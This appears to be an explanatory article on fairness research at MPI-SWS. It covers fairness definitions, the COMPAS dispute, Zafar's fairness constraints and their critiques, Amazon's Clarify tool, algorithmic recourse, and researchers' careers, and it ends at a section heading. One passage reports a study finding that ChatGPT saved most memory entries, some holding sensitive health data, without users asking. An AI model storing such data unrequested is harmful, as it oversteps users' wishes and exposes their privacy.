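# Fairness and human-centric machine learning researchers from MPI-SWS and their later careers

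## Who worked on fairness and human-centric machine learning at MPI-SWS, and where did they go?

The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) is a German computer science research institute with sites in Saarbrücken and Kaiserslautern. According to its *Alumni News*, it was founded at the end of 2004. Most of its groups study how to build software that is correct, secure and fast. From about 2015, two of the groups also studied what would make a program's recommendations fair when it learns from past records whom to recommend for a loan, a job interview or release on bail. This question also involves law and ethics.

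Krishna Gummadi, a director of the institute, heads its Networked Systems group. Manuel Gomez Rodriguez heads the Human-Centric Machine Learning group. Machine learning programs find patterns in data and use them to predict or decide. Human-centric design starts from the people who use such a program to make decisions or are affected by those decisions. MPI-SWS's *AI, Computing and Society* reports two grants to Gomez Rodriguez from the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research. One paid for a project on human-centred machine learning that was due to end in 2025. The other, announced in December 2024, provides about €2 million over five years for work on counterfactual reasoning, which considers how things would have turned out if someone had acted differently.

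Seven researchers from these groups helped to shape the field. Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Nina Grgić-Hlača, Till Speicher and Asia Biega were doctoral students of Gummadi's, two jointly with advisers at other Max Planck institutes. Stratis Tsirtsis was a doctoral student of Gomez Rodriguez's, and Isabel Valera and Abir De were postdoctoral researchers in his group. Others at MPI-SWS included Abhijnan Chakraborty, a postdoc with Gummadi around 2018 who studied bias in trending news, and Meike Zehlike. Zehlike's own account, *Meike Zehlike*, describes a doctorate on fair ranking between Humboldt University in Berlin and MPI-SWS that lasted until 2021, followed by a job at the online retailer Zalando.

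### From social media to decisions about people

Gummadi's early work was on broadband networks, peer-to-peer systems and cloud computing, not fairness or machine learning. He then turned to services through which very large numbers of people exchange information, such as Facebook, Twitter, Wikipedia and Yelp. He calls these "social computing systems" on his research page from about 2018, *Krishna P. Gummadi*. His group collected data from these services at scale and ran surveys and experiments with their users.

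At first the group mostly studied what users did, but over time it looked more often at how the platforms' algorithms affected them. In a 2015 paper, Chakraborty and others considered whether lists of trending stories distort news coverage. In 2017 Juhi Kulshrestha, Zafar and others measured political bias in social media search, and Chakraborty and others studied the demographics of the people who make topics trend. All of this work concerns algorithms that distribute attention, which is scarce, and may give some people less of it than others. The fairness papers address recognisably the same problem in decisions about loans or bail.

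Gomez Rodriguez, Gummadi, Valera and Zafar moved together from research on social media to research on fairness. Gomez Rodriguez and Gummadi published on information overload in social media in 2014, and that December Valera joined them for a workshop paper on how competing products spread through social networks. Zafar was meanwhile publishing on how to sample Twitter and find trustworthy news there. In July 2015 the four presented *Fairness Constraints*, on training a program to decide fairly, at a workshop in Lille. Gummadi taught a course on human and algorithmic decision making the following winter.

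Work on the older subject continued alongside the new. Zafar was still publishing social media papers in 2016. Speicher's 2018 study of discrimination through targeted advertising belongs to both lines of work, and the spread of information through networks remains one of De's research interests. Tsirtsis, who came later and worked mainly on decision support, has also worked on a topic close to Gummadi's earlier research. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) model what happens when an AI system rewrites the posts that users of a social network exchange, and find that a small slant in the rewriting can grow as it passes from user to user.

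### Disparate treatment, impact and mistreatment

Much of the early work at MPI-SWS relies on three definitions. Each refers to a sensitive attribute, a trait such as race or gender that should not wrongly influence a decision.

- **Disparate treatment** means giving different decisions to people who differ only in a sensitive attribute.
- **Disparate impact** means giving favourable decisions to one group more often than to another, whatever the intention.
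- **Disparate mistreatment** means making errors more often for one group than for another.

The first two terms come from US anti-discrimination law. Zafar, Valera, Gomez Rodriguez and Gummadi added the third in a paper they presented at a workshop in November 2016 and at the World Wide Web conference in April 2017.

An invented example shows how the three differ. A lender has eight applicants, four from group A and four from group B, and knows only their incomes and groups. The table also shows who would repay and the outcomes under three possible rules. Under the low cut-off, the lender approves anyone with an income of at least €30,000. The high cut-off raises the minimum to €50,000, and the split cut-off sets it at €40,000 for group A and €30,000 for group B.

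| Applicant | Income | Would repay? | Low cut-off | High cut-off | Split cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | €50,000 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| A2 | €40,000 | Yes | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| A3 | €30,000 | Yes | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| A4 | €20,000 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| B1 | €50,000 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| B2 | €30,000 | Yes | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
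| B3 | €20,000 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| B4 | €20,000 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The low cut-off makes no mistakes and doesn't use group membership, but it has a disparate impact because it approves three of the four applicants in group A and two of the four in group B. The high cut-off approves one applicant in each group, which removes that gap. But it turns away two of the three people in group A who would have repaid (67%) and one of the two in group B (50%), and this difference is disparate mistreatment.

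The split cut-off approves two people in each group, but it refuses A3 and approves B2, who has the same income, which is disparate treatment. It also causes disparate mistreatment, because A3 would have repaid and no one in group B is wrongly refused. A lender might still defend the split cut-off if group B had suffered discrimination in the past. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) use the term "affirmative algorithms" for systems that deliberately give priority to historically marginalised groups.

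Could a cleverer lender avoid all three problems? With a single income cut-off, only by approving everybody or nobody. A little algebra shows that the trouble is general. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of repayers whom the lender approves, and *f* the share of non-repayers whom it approves. The group's approval rate is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If the lender makes errors at the same rates in both groups, *t* and *f* are the same for both, and the gap between their approval rates comes to

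(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) × (*t* − *f*).

The difference in approval rates is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the lender approves bad risks as often as good ones, which is no better than choosing at random. So when the groups repay at different rates, a useful rule with equal error rates has unequal approval rates.

The choice between the two kinds of equality depends a good deal on the data. Measuring disparate impact requires only a count of decisions, but measuring disparate mistreatment also requires knowing who would have repaid, which a lender normally learns only about people it lent to. If the recorded outcomes result from prejudice, equal error rates measured against them are weak evidence of fairness.

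### COMPAS and the 2016 dispute

The term "disparate mistreatment" emerged during a public dispute over the error rates of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants in US courts from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica was alleging disparate mistreatment, as defined above, though the term did not yet exist.

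Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score indicated about the same risk of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race. Among defendants with a medium or high score, about 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides had their sums right. Write *p* now for the share of a group that reoffends, *v* for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *t* for the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false positive rate, meaning the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, must then equal

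*t* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*.

In the Broward County data, the reoffending rate *p* was about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that *v*, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, hardly differed between the groups. But if *v* is the same in both groups and *p* is not, the group with the higher *p* has a higher rate of false alarms, unless the tool also flags a smaller share of that group's reoffenders. COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and 52% of white reoffenders, which widened the gap in false alarms.

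Alexandra Chouldechova proved a general result of this kind in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved another. Lima and colleagues, writing nine years later, assume that many fairness criteria conflict mathematically. The proofs don't settle which equality a court should prefer. They also don't fix a weakness in the data. Crimes that never led to an arrest are missing from the record, so measured "reoffending" depends on the police. If the police watch one group more closely, *p* will be too high for that group.

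ProPublica put its data online, and researchers have tested fairness methods on it ever since. The work at MPI-SWS began before the dispute, since the Lille workshop took place ten months before ProPublica's article. The paper on disparate mistreatment came six months after the article.

### Seven careers

The table shows each person's position at MPI-SWS and what they did afterwards. A date in the last column is the latest for which there is evidence that the person held the post, except where it is marked "since".

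| Researcher | At MPI-SWS | Adviser or group | Posts in between | Latest documented post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhammad Bilal Zafar | Doctoral researcher, 2012–2018; PhD 2019 | Gummadi | Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020; Amazon Web Services, 2020–2024 | Professor, Ruhr University Bochum, since 1 April 2024 |
| Isabel Valera | Postdoc, after a PhD in 2014 | Gomez Rodriguez's group | Postdoc, University of Cambridge; group leader, MPI for Intelligent Systems | Full professor, Saarland University, since April 2020; also adjunct faculty at MPI-SWS (2026) |
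| Nina Grgić-Hlača | Doctoral student; first fairness paper 2016 | Gummadi and Christoph Engel | None documented | Researcher at MPI-SWS and the MPI for Research on Collective Goods (May 2025) |
| Till Speicher | Doctoral student; first fairness paper 2018 | Gummadi | None documented | Doctoral student, MPI-SWS (March 2024) |
| Abir De | Postdoc, before 2020 | Gomez Rodriguez's group | None documented | Assistant professor, IIT Bombay, since January 2020 (late 2025) |
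| Stratis Tsirtsis | Doctoral student; defended August 2025 | Gomez Rodriguez | Stanford University (visitor) and Meta (intern), both 2023, during the doctorate | Postdoc, Hasso Plattner Institute (May 2026) |
| Asia Biega | Doctoral student, jointly with the MPI for Informatics | Gummadi and Gerhard Weikum | Postdoc, Microsoft Research Montréal | Tenure-track faculty, MPI for Security and Privacy (early 2021) |

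Zafar went from MPI-SWS to Bosch in 2018 and joined Amazon Web Services in Berlin in 2020. He spent a total of five and a half years in industry, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Bilal Zafar Wants to Make AI Fairer*. His doctorate is from Saarland University, and in 2021 the Max Planck Society gave him its Otto Hahn Medal for young scientists.

Valera already had a doctorate when she co-wrote the early fairness papers with Zafar, who was a student. She says in *Isabel Valera* that she received it from the University Carlos III in Madrid in 2014 and came to MPI-SWS as a postdoc. She later led the Probabilistic Learning group at the MPI for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. She now holds a chair on the same Saarbrücken campus as MPI-SWS and an adjunct post at MPI-SWS itself.

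MPI-SWS shares credit for Biega's doctorate with the MPI for Informatics, where her other adviser, Weikum, worked. MPI-SWS's *Joanna Asia Biega* lists her as a former doctoral student, but she names both institutes. She first published with Weikum in 2014 and with Gummadi in 2016. Her thesis, *Enhancing Privacy and Fairness in Search Systems*, covers interests of both advisers. After Montréal, she set up the Responsible Computing group at the MPI for Security and Privacy.

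De does not appear to have been promoted since he joined IIT Bombay, one of India's leading engineering universities. In late 2025, he still used the title of assistant professor in *Abir De*, along with the Bhide Family Chair, which he holds from 2025 to 2028.

Tsirtsis was on the academic job market in early 2025. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's page *Stratis Tsirtsis*, he is in the Technology & Regulation group that Sandra Wachter leads at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam. His May 2026 paper with her on AI and collective opinion also lists him at the institute, so he was still there nine months after his defence.

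The later positions of Grgić-Hlača and Speicher are harder to determine. An undated speaker biography on Underline, *Nina Grgić-Hlača*, describes her as a doctoral student at two institutes, advised by the computer scientist Gummadi and the legal scholar Engel, with an earlier degree in information science and philosophy from Zagreb. Her May 2025 paper with Lima lists the same two institutes but no job title, so it does not show whether she had finished her doctorate by then.

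Speicher helped teach a course on systems for large language models at Saarland University in the winter of 2023–24. He presented his thesis proposal, *On Fairness, Invariance and Memorization in Machine Decision and DeepLearning Algorithms*, at MPI-SWS on 26 March 2024. There is no later record of a defence or a new post.

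## How do Zafar's fairness constraints work, and what did he do at Amazon and in Bochum?

The simplest kind of program that learns from past loan applications multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and approves anyone whose total is above zero. Training finds the weights and constant that best fit the past decisions. If those decisions favoured men, the trained program will probably favour men too. Leaving gender out of the data doesn't prevent this, because facts such as occupation and working hours correlate with gender.

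Zafar spent much of his doctorate on ways to change the training to prevent this. He names Gummadi and Gomez Rodriguez as his advisers on his page. They and Valera co-authored the three papers that set out his methods.

### The covariance constraint

The first method adds one condition to the training. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, whose final version appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2017, start from each person's score *d*(*x*), the total described above. They call it the signed distance to the decision boundary: it is positive for people the program approves, negative for people it refuses, and close to zero for borderline cases. Let *z* be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, *z̄* its average, and *N* the number of people in the training data. The weights must then satisfy

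|(1/*N*) Σ (*z*<sub>i</sub> − *z̄*) *d*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)| ≤ *c*.

The quantity between the bars is the covariance between group membership and score. The user picks the limit *c*, and a lower limit generally means more equal decisions and less accuracy. The covariance equals *z̄*(1 − *z̄*) times the difference between the two groups' average scores, so when *c* is zero, both groups must have the same average score.

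US regulators already had a test for disparate impact, the "80% rule", under which one group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other's. But it is hard to train a model directly to meet a requirement such as equal approval rates, because the rates change in jumps. A small change in the model's weights usually leaves every decision the same, until one more small change flips someone's result. Training algorithms work by following slopes downhill, and approval rates give them no slope to follow.

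Average scores change smoothly as the weights change. In a linear classifier, they are a linear function of the weights, so the condition confines the weights to the region between two flat boundaries. The training error of common methods such as logistic regression is convex, or bowl-shaped, and remains so within that region. If no small permitted change to the weights reduces the error, no large one will either, so the computer can find the best permitted weights about as easily as before.

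Training needs each person's group, but the finished program does not use it, so the method also avoids disparate treatment. Zafar and his co-authors also offered a reversed version, which makes the covariance as small as possible while keeping the training error within a chosen margin of its minimum. They had in mind the "business necessity" clause in US law, which lets an employer justify some disparate impact if it is the least that the job allows.

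They tested the method on two public datasets. The Adult data describe 45,222 people, and the task is to predict, without favouring men, who earns more than $50,000 a year. The Bank data describe 41,188 clients, and the task is to predict who will take out a term deposit, with age as the sensitive attribute. The method was slightly more accurate on Adult and slightly less accurate on Bank than an earlier method that needs the sensitive attribute at decision time. A method that resamples the training data never reached the 80% mark.

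In the Bank result, the program equalised the two age groups entirely by moving people out of the favourable class. The reversed version can prevent this by requiring that people whom the ordinary program would approve stay approved, but this reduces accuracy further.

### What the constraint misses

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates. For example, if the two people in group 0 both score 1 and the two in group 1 score −1 and 3, each group averages 1. Since *z̄* is 0.5, the sum is (−0.5 × 1) + (−0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × 3) = 0. The covariance is therefore zero, which satisfies even the strictest limit, but the program approves all of group 0 and only half of group 1.

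Changing the constant shows the problem more clearly, because it raises or lowers everyone's score by the same amount without changing the difference between the averages.

| Change to the constant | Group 0 scores | Group 1 scores | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | −1, 3 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Lowered by 2 | −1, −1 | −3, 1 | 0% | 50% | 0 |
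| Raised by 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

So the same constraint accepts a program that favours group 0, one that favours group 1 and one that approves everybody. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derived an equivalent constraint and noted that the approval threshold does not appear in it. The paper described this as convenient because it keeps the constraint linear.

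In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) criticized Zafar's constraint on this point. They proved that the constant drops out of it and out of a closely related constraint by Michele Donini and others, then measured how much this matters in practice. They set the limit to zero, making the constraint as strict as possible, and compared the results with those of their own method, SearchFair. SearchFair adds an adjustable penalty for unfairness during training and retunes it until the measured gap in approval rates is close to zero. The table gives that gap in percentage points for three of their six datasets. A "flexible" model is one whose boundary can curve.

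| Data and model | No constraint | Zafar's constraint | SearchFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 25 | 21 | 2 |
| CelebA, flexible | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| Adult, linear | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult, flexible | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| Dutch census, linear | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Dutch census, flexible | 16 | 13 | 2 |

The constraint works worst on CelebA, where the task is to predict from descriptions of celebrity photographs whether the person is smiling, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The linear model's average scores for men and women were almost equal (a difference of 0.02), but its rates of favourable predictions still differed by 21 points. SearchFair closed the gap but made more errors, 19% against 16%. On Adult, both methods reached a gap of zero, but only by making nearly the same prediction for everyone.

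The flexible models did badly because they can meet the condition by giving extreme scores to a few people, which shifts a group's average but barely changes its approval rate. Lohaus and colleagues had first tuned each model for accuracy alone. When they tuned for fairness as well, Zafar's constraint did about as well as SearchFair on most of the datasets, though still not with the linear model on CelebA. They objected that it is then unclear whether the fairness comes from the constraint or the tuning. That seems right to me as a theoretical point, but a bank that checks the approval rates of its finished model may not care.

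Zafar and colleagues had conceded part of this in their 2015 paper, writing that they had only observed the link between covariance and approval rates in experiments and that deriving it would be hard. They also claimed that equal approval rates bring the covariance close to zero in a large enough dataset, which is not true in general. For example, scores of 1 and −1 in one group and 5 and −1 in the other give equal approval rates but a covariance of 0.5. SearchFair's linear model on CelebA is a real example, where the two groups' approval rates are nearly equal but their average scores differ by 0.42.

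*Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) criticises Zafar's approximation because it can push all the weights towards zero, which makes the model fair but useless. It also reports that constraining the approval rates directly often leaves many people with scores so close to zero that a slight change in the data reverses the decision. A model can then look fair on the training data but not on new applicants. With an adjustment for this problem, the paper's own method did better than Zafar's on new data.

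Zafar's team published Python code for the covariance constraint, and the open-source library scikit-lego includes a version of logistic regression with that constraint built in.

### Equal error rates and COMPAS

For disparate mistreatment, *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) keeps the covariance but replaces each person's score with a measure of error. This measure is zero if the program decides correctly, and otherwise a negative number whose size grows with the distance from the boundary. The method counts only errors about people whose true outcome was negative to equalise false positive rates, and only errors about people whose true outcome was positive to equalise false negative rates.

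This makes the problem non-convex, because the new condition is a difference between two convex functions. The team solved it with a heuristic that works well in practice but may not find the best solution. The method also cannot equalise the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend, the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

The main test used ProPublica's data on 5,278 black and white defendants. The team trained its own program to predict reoffending rather than adjusting the COMPAS scores. The program used age, gender, race, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge. Without constraints, it was right 66.8% of the time. Its false positive rate was 35% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants, and its false negative rate was 31% for black defendants and 61% for white defendants. The next table shows how far three methods narrowed these gaps when set to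 narrow both at once. Each gap is the rate for black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 66.8% | 18 | −30 |
| Zafar's constraints | 66.1% | 3 | −11 |
| Heavier penalties for one group's errors | 66.0% | 1 | −9 |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | 64.5% | −1 | −1 |

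Most of the disparity went away, and accuracy fell by less than one point. That result is striking, but it is weaker evidence for this particular method, because a simple baseline that the team built for comparison (third row) did slightly better on both gaps at almost the same accuracy. On artificial data, however, the baseline was erratic, and in one case its accuracy fell to 38%.

The last row shows a method that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published in 2016. It nearly closed both gaps but lost more accuracy, and it needs each defendant's race to pick the cut-off. Zafar and colleagues present not needing this information as the main advantage of their own method. However, their program used race in the COMPAS test, so that test does not show the advantage. They demonstrated it only on artificial data, where accuracy was about five points lower without the sensitive attribute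 than with it. They blamed the gaps that remained in the COMPAS test on the small training set of 2,639 people.

### Preference instead of parity

A program can reach parity by taking favourable decisions away from one group without giving the other any more, as happened with the Bank data. Zafar, Valera and colleagues, including Adrian Weller of Cambridge, addressed this in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017) by borrowing two ideas from the economics of fair division.

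- **Preferred treatment** allows a separate rule for each group, provided that no group would get more approvals under another group's rule. Economists call such a division envy-free.
- **Preferred impact** requires that every group get at least as many approvals as it would under a rule with equal approval rates.

In the previous section's example of a lender with eight applicants, the split cut-off approves two people in each group. It fails preferred treatment because group A would get three approvals under group B's lower cut-off. The single cut-off of €30,000, which was unfair by the standard of parity, passes because both groups face the same rule. It also offers preferred impact over the split cut-off, since group A gets three approvals instead of two and group B still gets two.

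On artificial data, a program without constraints was 87% accurate and one with parity was 57% accurate. Preferred impact raised accuracy from 57% to 76%, and preferred treatment kept it at 87%. The team then used three real datasets: COMPAS, Adult and records of police stops in New York. On these, preferred treatment was about as accurate as no constraint, and preferred impact was more accurate than parity, most clearly on the police data. Requiring both preferred treatment and preferred impact was slightly less accurate than parity on Adult.

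The gains from preferred treatment are open to some doubt, because it can leave a large gap between groups. In the artificial data, the program that satisfied it approved 20% of one group and 84% of the other, compared with 16% and 85% without the constraint. The first group had no reason for envy, because the other group's rule would have approved only 17% of its members, but few people would call the outcome fair on that ground alone. Zafar and colleagues accept that parity is sometimes the right goal, and that a group can prefer a set of decisions that some of its members would reject. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) considers envy-freeness as an alternative to existing notions of fairness between individuals. It describes the 2017 results as purely empirical and notes that they cover only decisions with one desirable outcome.

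### Amazon: measuring bias for customers

At Amazon Web Services, Zafar worked on SageMaker Clarify, a product for companies that build their own models. Launched in December 2020, it computes measures of bias and estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the product's design and first months of use. Its first author, Michaela Hardt, is not the Hardt of the 2016 method. Its 21 authors include Zafar and Donini, whose own fairness constraint drew the same criticism as Zafar's.

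Before training, Clarify checks whether a group has few examples in the data and whether favourable outcomes are less common for that group. After training, it compares the model's predictions across groups. Once the model is in use, Clarify repeats the measurements on a schedule, such as every hour, and raises an alert if a measure falls outside the range the customer set. To avoid false alarms from small samples, it first computes a 95% confidence interval and checks whether it overlaps with the range.

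Several of Clarify's measures correspond closely to the MPI-SWS definitions. "Disparate impact" is the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, the same quantity as in the 80% rule. No measure is called disparate mistreatment, but the "accuracy difference" covers errors of all kinds, and the "recall difference" is the gap in false negative rates with the sign reversed. The paper describes no measure corresponding to the preference-based notions and no way to train a model under a fairness constraint. Customers have to decide what to do about any disparity Clarify finds.

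A demonstration with 1,000 German credit applications shows what a customer sees. In the data, foreign workers and other applicants had good credit at almost the same rate, but the trained model approved foreign workers at 73% of the rate for everyone else, below the 80% mark. Its recall was also 13 points lower for foreign workers. However, about 97% of the applicants were foreign workers, so the comparison group had roughly 30 people, too few for much confidence in either figure.

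In the first few months, customers used explanations more than bias checks, with 64% of jobs computing the importance of inputs and 36% computing bias. Hardt and colleagues describe two customers in detail, and both used explanations: the lender Zopa for suspected fraud, and the German football league for its estimates of how likely a shot is to score.

The biggest lesson about usability was that people do not read documentation. Early users had to write a configuration file by hand and often got it wrong, so the team replaced it with menus for choosing, for instance, which column to check for bias. Such changes, together with automatic configuration in another Amazon product, cut failures by 75%. Choosing a bias measure was harder to simplify. When customers asked which one mattered, the team could only say that it depends on the application, because no model can be free of every bias at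 once. They recommended involving legal and policy staff, as well as the people affected.

### Bochum: language models

Zafar's AI and Society group in Bochum mostly studies large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to RC Trust, the research centre it belongs to, the group's current questions include how far good benchmark scores reflect understanding and how compressing a model to run faster affects its accuracy.

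He still works with Gummadi. Both co-wrote *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT's "memory", the notes the chatbot keeps about a user for later conversations. The researchers asked 80 regular users to request their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donate it. The files contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80. Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of the entries, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without an explicit request.

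OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. Yet 7% of the entries contained data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, most often about health, and 28% contained personal data of some kind. About half (52%) recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure. Most entries (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said.

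Some of these figures are rough. The team identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so a request phrased differently would be counted as ChatGPT's initiative. A language model sorted the entries into legal categories, and its labels matched those of human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100. Even with generous corrections, users would have started only a small minority of the entries. Dash and colleagues also trained models to reword a user's question to reveal less. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer allowed the sensitive inference, and they kept most of the original meaning.

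Zafar wrote a second study without Gummadi, together with researchers at IIT Kharagpur in India. Language models make more factual errors in languages for which they had little training text. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked whether the tools that detect such errors also perform worse in those languages. They tested four models and three detectors on questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One detector is a small network trained on the language model's internal activity as it begins to answer. The other two run the same question through the model several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of possible error.

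The models' accuracy fell sharply outside English, but the detectors' performance often fell several times less, and in some cases it improved. The detector that uses internal activity did best, but it has to learn from examples in the language concerned and did poorly when trained only on English. A model still gives more wrong answers in Bengali than in English, but software has a similar chance of identifying them in either language.

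Datta and colleagues place their work in the literature on models that perform worse for under-represented groups. They compare error rates across languages, much as the COMPAS paper compared them across races. Unlike that paper, they leave the model unchanged and use detectors to flag answers that are likely to be wrong.

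## What did Valera, De and Tsirtsis contribute on decisions that involve both people and algorithms?

Zafar's methods learn from a fixed set of past cases in which everyone's outcome is recorded. Lenders and courts rarely have such complete records, and the people they turn down may change their circumstances and try again. Isabel Valera, Abir De and Stratis Tsirtsis all studied these more realistic decisions, in which people act before, after or alongside the algorithm.

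### Selective labels

A lender sees repayment only for the loans it granted. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome a program learns from. If an early rule refused everyone from one district, the lender has no repayment data from that district that could show the rule was wrong.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez, Valera and colleagues, 2019; presented at AISTATS 2020) used US credit scores to simulate the damage that can come from training a model on the results of earlier lending decisions. The simulated bank needed borrowers to repay 70% of its loans to break even. It first lent to everyone above a starting score, then trained a model on the results and lent to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeded 70%. When the starting score was 650 or higher, the trained rule was essentially useless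 to the bank, even though each simulation drew 10,000 scores. The rule approved black and white applicants at similar rates, so it would have passed a check for disparate impact alone.

A lower starting score helps, but any fixed cut-off leaves some people untested. Many learning algorithms also change a model only when it makes a mistake on its training data. If everyone the bank approved has repaid, the model has made no visible mistakes, so it stays the same and the bank never approves anyone it used to refuse. Kilbertus and his co-authors proved that a bank in this position cannot reach the best rule, however long it collects data.

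They therefore dropped the separate predictor and trained the decision policy itself. The policy gives each applicant a probability of approval, π(*x*), which may be small but is never zero. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average of π(*x*) × (*P*(*x*) − *c*), minus (λ/2) × (gap in approval rates)²,

where *P*(*x*) is the applicant's chance of repaying, *c* is the break-even rate and λ sets how much the gap between groups matters.

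The lender still has few records of people it rarely approves, so the method gives those records more weight. Suppose the lender approves 10 of 100 applicants with low scores, and eight of them repay. Each approved applicant counts as ten, so the method estimates that 80 of the 100 would have repaid. That is above 70%, so the lender learns that it should approve them all, which it could not have learned by refusing all 100.

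The drawback of this approach is that chance decides some cases. Kilbertus and colleagues rule out an initial period of deciding every case by coin flip, which in a court would mean releasing defendants at random. For lending, they suggest always approving applicants who the current model predicts will repay and randomising only among the rest. They leave open whether a court could accept even that. The statistical estimates also become erratic when the chance of approval is very small, because the few applicants approved despite those odds count very heavily.

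### Recourse when income also raises savings

When someone is refused a loan, a counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for her to get it. Algorithmic recourse means actions she can take to reverse the decision. The changes in the explanation and the actions she needs to take differ when one fact about her affects another.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least €60,000. An applicant earns €40,000 and has saved €8,000, so she is €12,000 short. If her savings stayed the same, she would need to earn €12,000 more. But a higher income usually raises savings too. Suppose people typically save €10,000 less than half their income. At her income that would be €10,000, so her savings are €2,000 below the typical amount. The causal method keeps this €2,000 gap fixed and calculates how a higher income would change her savings. If she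 earned €48,000, she would have savings of €24,000 − €10,000 − €2,000 = €12,000, which would bring her total to €60,000. She therefore needs to earn €8,000 more, a third less than the €12,000 from the simpler calculation.

Valera developed this approach with Amir-Hossein Karimi and Bernhard Schölkopf. The program searches for the easiest actions that would reverse the decision once their knock-on effects are included. Ignoring those effects can also make the advice too optimistic. For example, taking a better-paid job might reset the applicant's years with her employer, which the lender may count against her.

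von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2022 with Valera as a co-author, asked whether recourse costs different groups the same. It need not, even when the decisions look fair. Take two groups with the same average income, one with incomes spread twice as widely, and a lender whose cut-off at the average predicts perfectly who will repay. It approves half of each group and makes no errors, so there is neither disparate impact nor disparate mistreatment. Yet the people it refuses in the more spread-out group are on average twice as far below the cut-off.

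The paper defines fair recourse in two ways. The group definition requires the average effort refused people need to reverse the decision to be the same in each group. The individual definition requires each person's effort to be the same as it would have been had she belonged to the other group, taking into account everything else about her that would have changed as a result. The individual definition is stricter, because individual advantages and disadvantages can cancel out in a group's average.

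In a case study on the Adult income data, the team compared hypothetical versions of a young married man in sales and found that the costs differed widely by nationality. For the US national, the lowest-cost route was a professional degree, at 6.2 on the study's scale, while for the foreign national it was self-employment with a 92-hour week, at 64.2. The comparison depends on a causal diagram that the team took from earlier papers, and the second suggestion would not be realistic advice.

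### What if nobody knows the causal model?

In the savings example, the formula linking income to savings was given. Real lenders do not have such a formula, and a wrong one produces wrong advice. Valera and her collaborators have proposed two ways to address this problem.

One option is to estimate the formula from data and recommend actions that have a high probability of success. In simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues found mostly the same trends with an estimated model as with the true one. However, they assumed that no hidden factor influences several recorded features at once. They could guarantee this because they generated the data themselves, but a bank could not guarantee it for real applicants.

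The other reply needs only a diagram of what influences what, without any formulas. Recourse is fair to individuals if the lender's program uses no information that the sensitive attribute affects, provided that everyone can take the same actions with the same effort. This can exclude a lot of useful information, and in one set of simulations accuracy fell from 89.5% to about 67%. Accuracy returned to 89.5% when the program also received the hidden personal factors behind the excluded features, like the €2,000 shortfall above, but the researchers knew their true values only because they had created the data.

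The second reply is less accurate but needs a weaker assumption than the first, which still needs a strong one. Neither makes it safe to give individuals precise advice when the causes are in dispute. The paper also raises the possibility of changing the circumstances instead of the program, for example with subsidies or tax breaks for the group that faces higher costs.

### Looking at the trade-offs before choosing a rule

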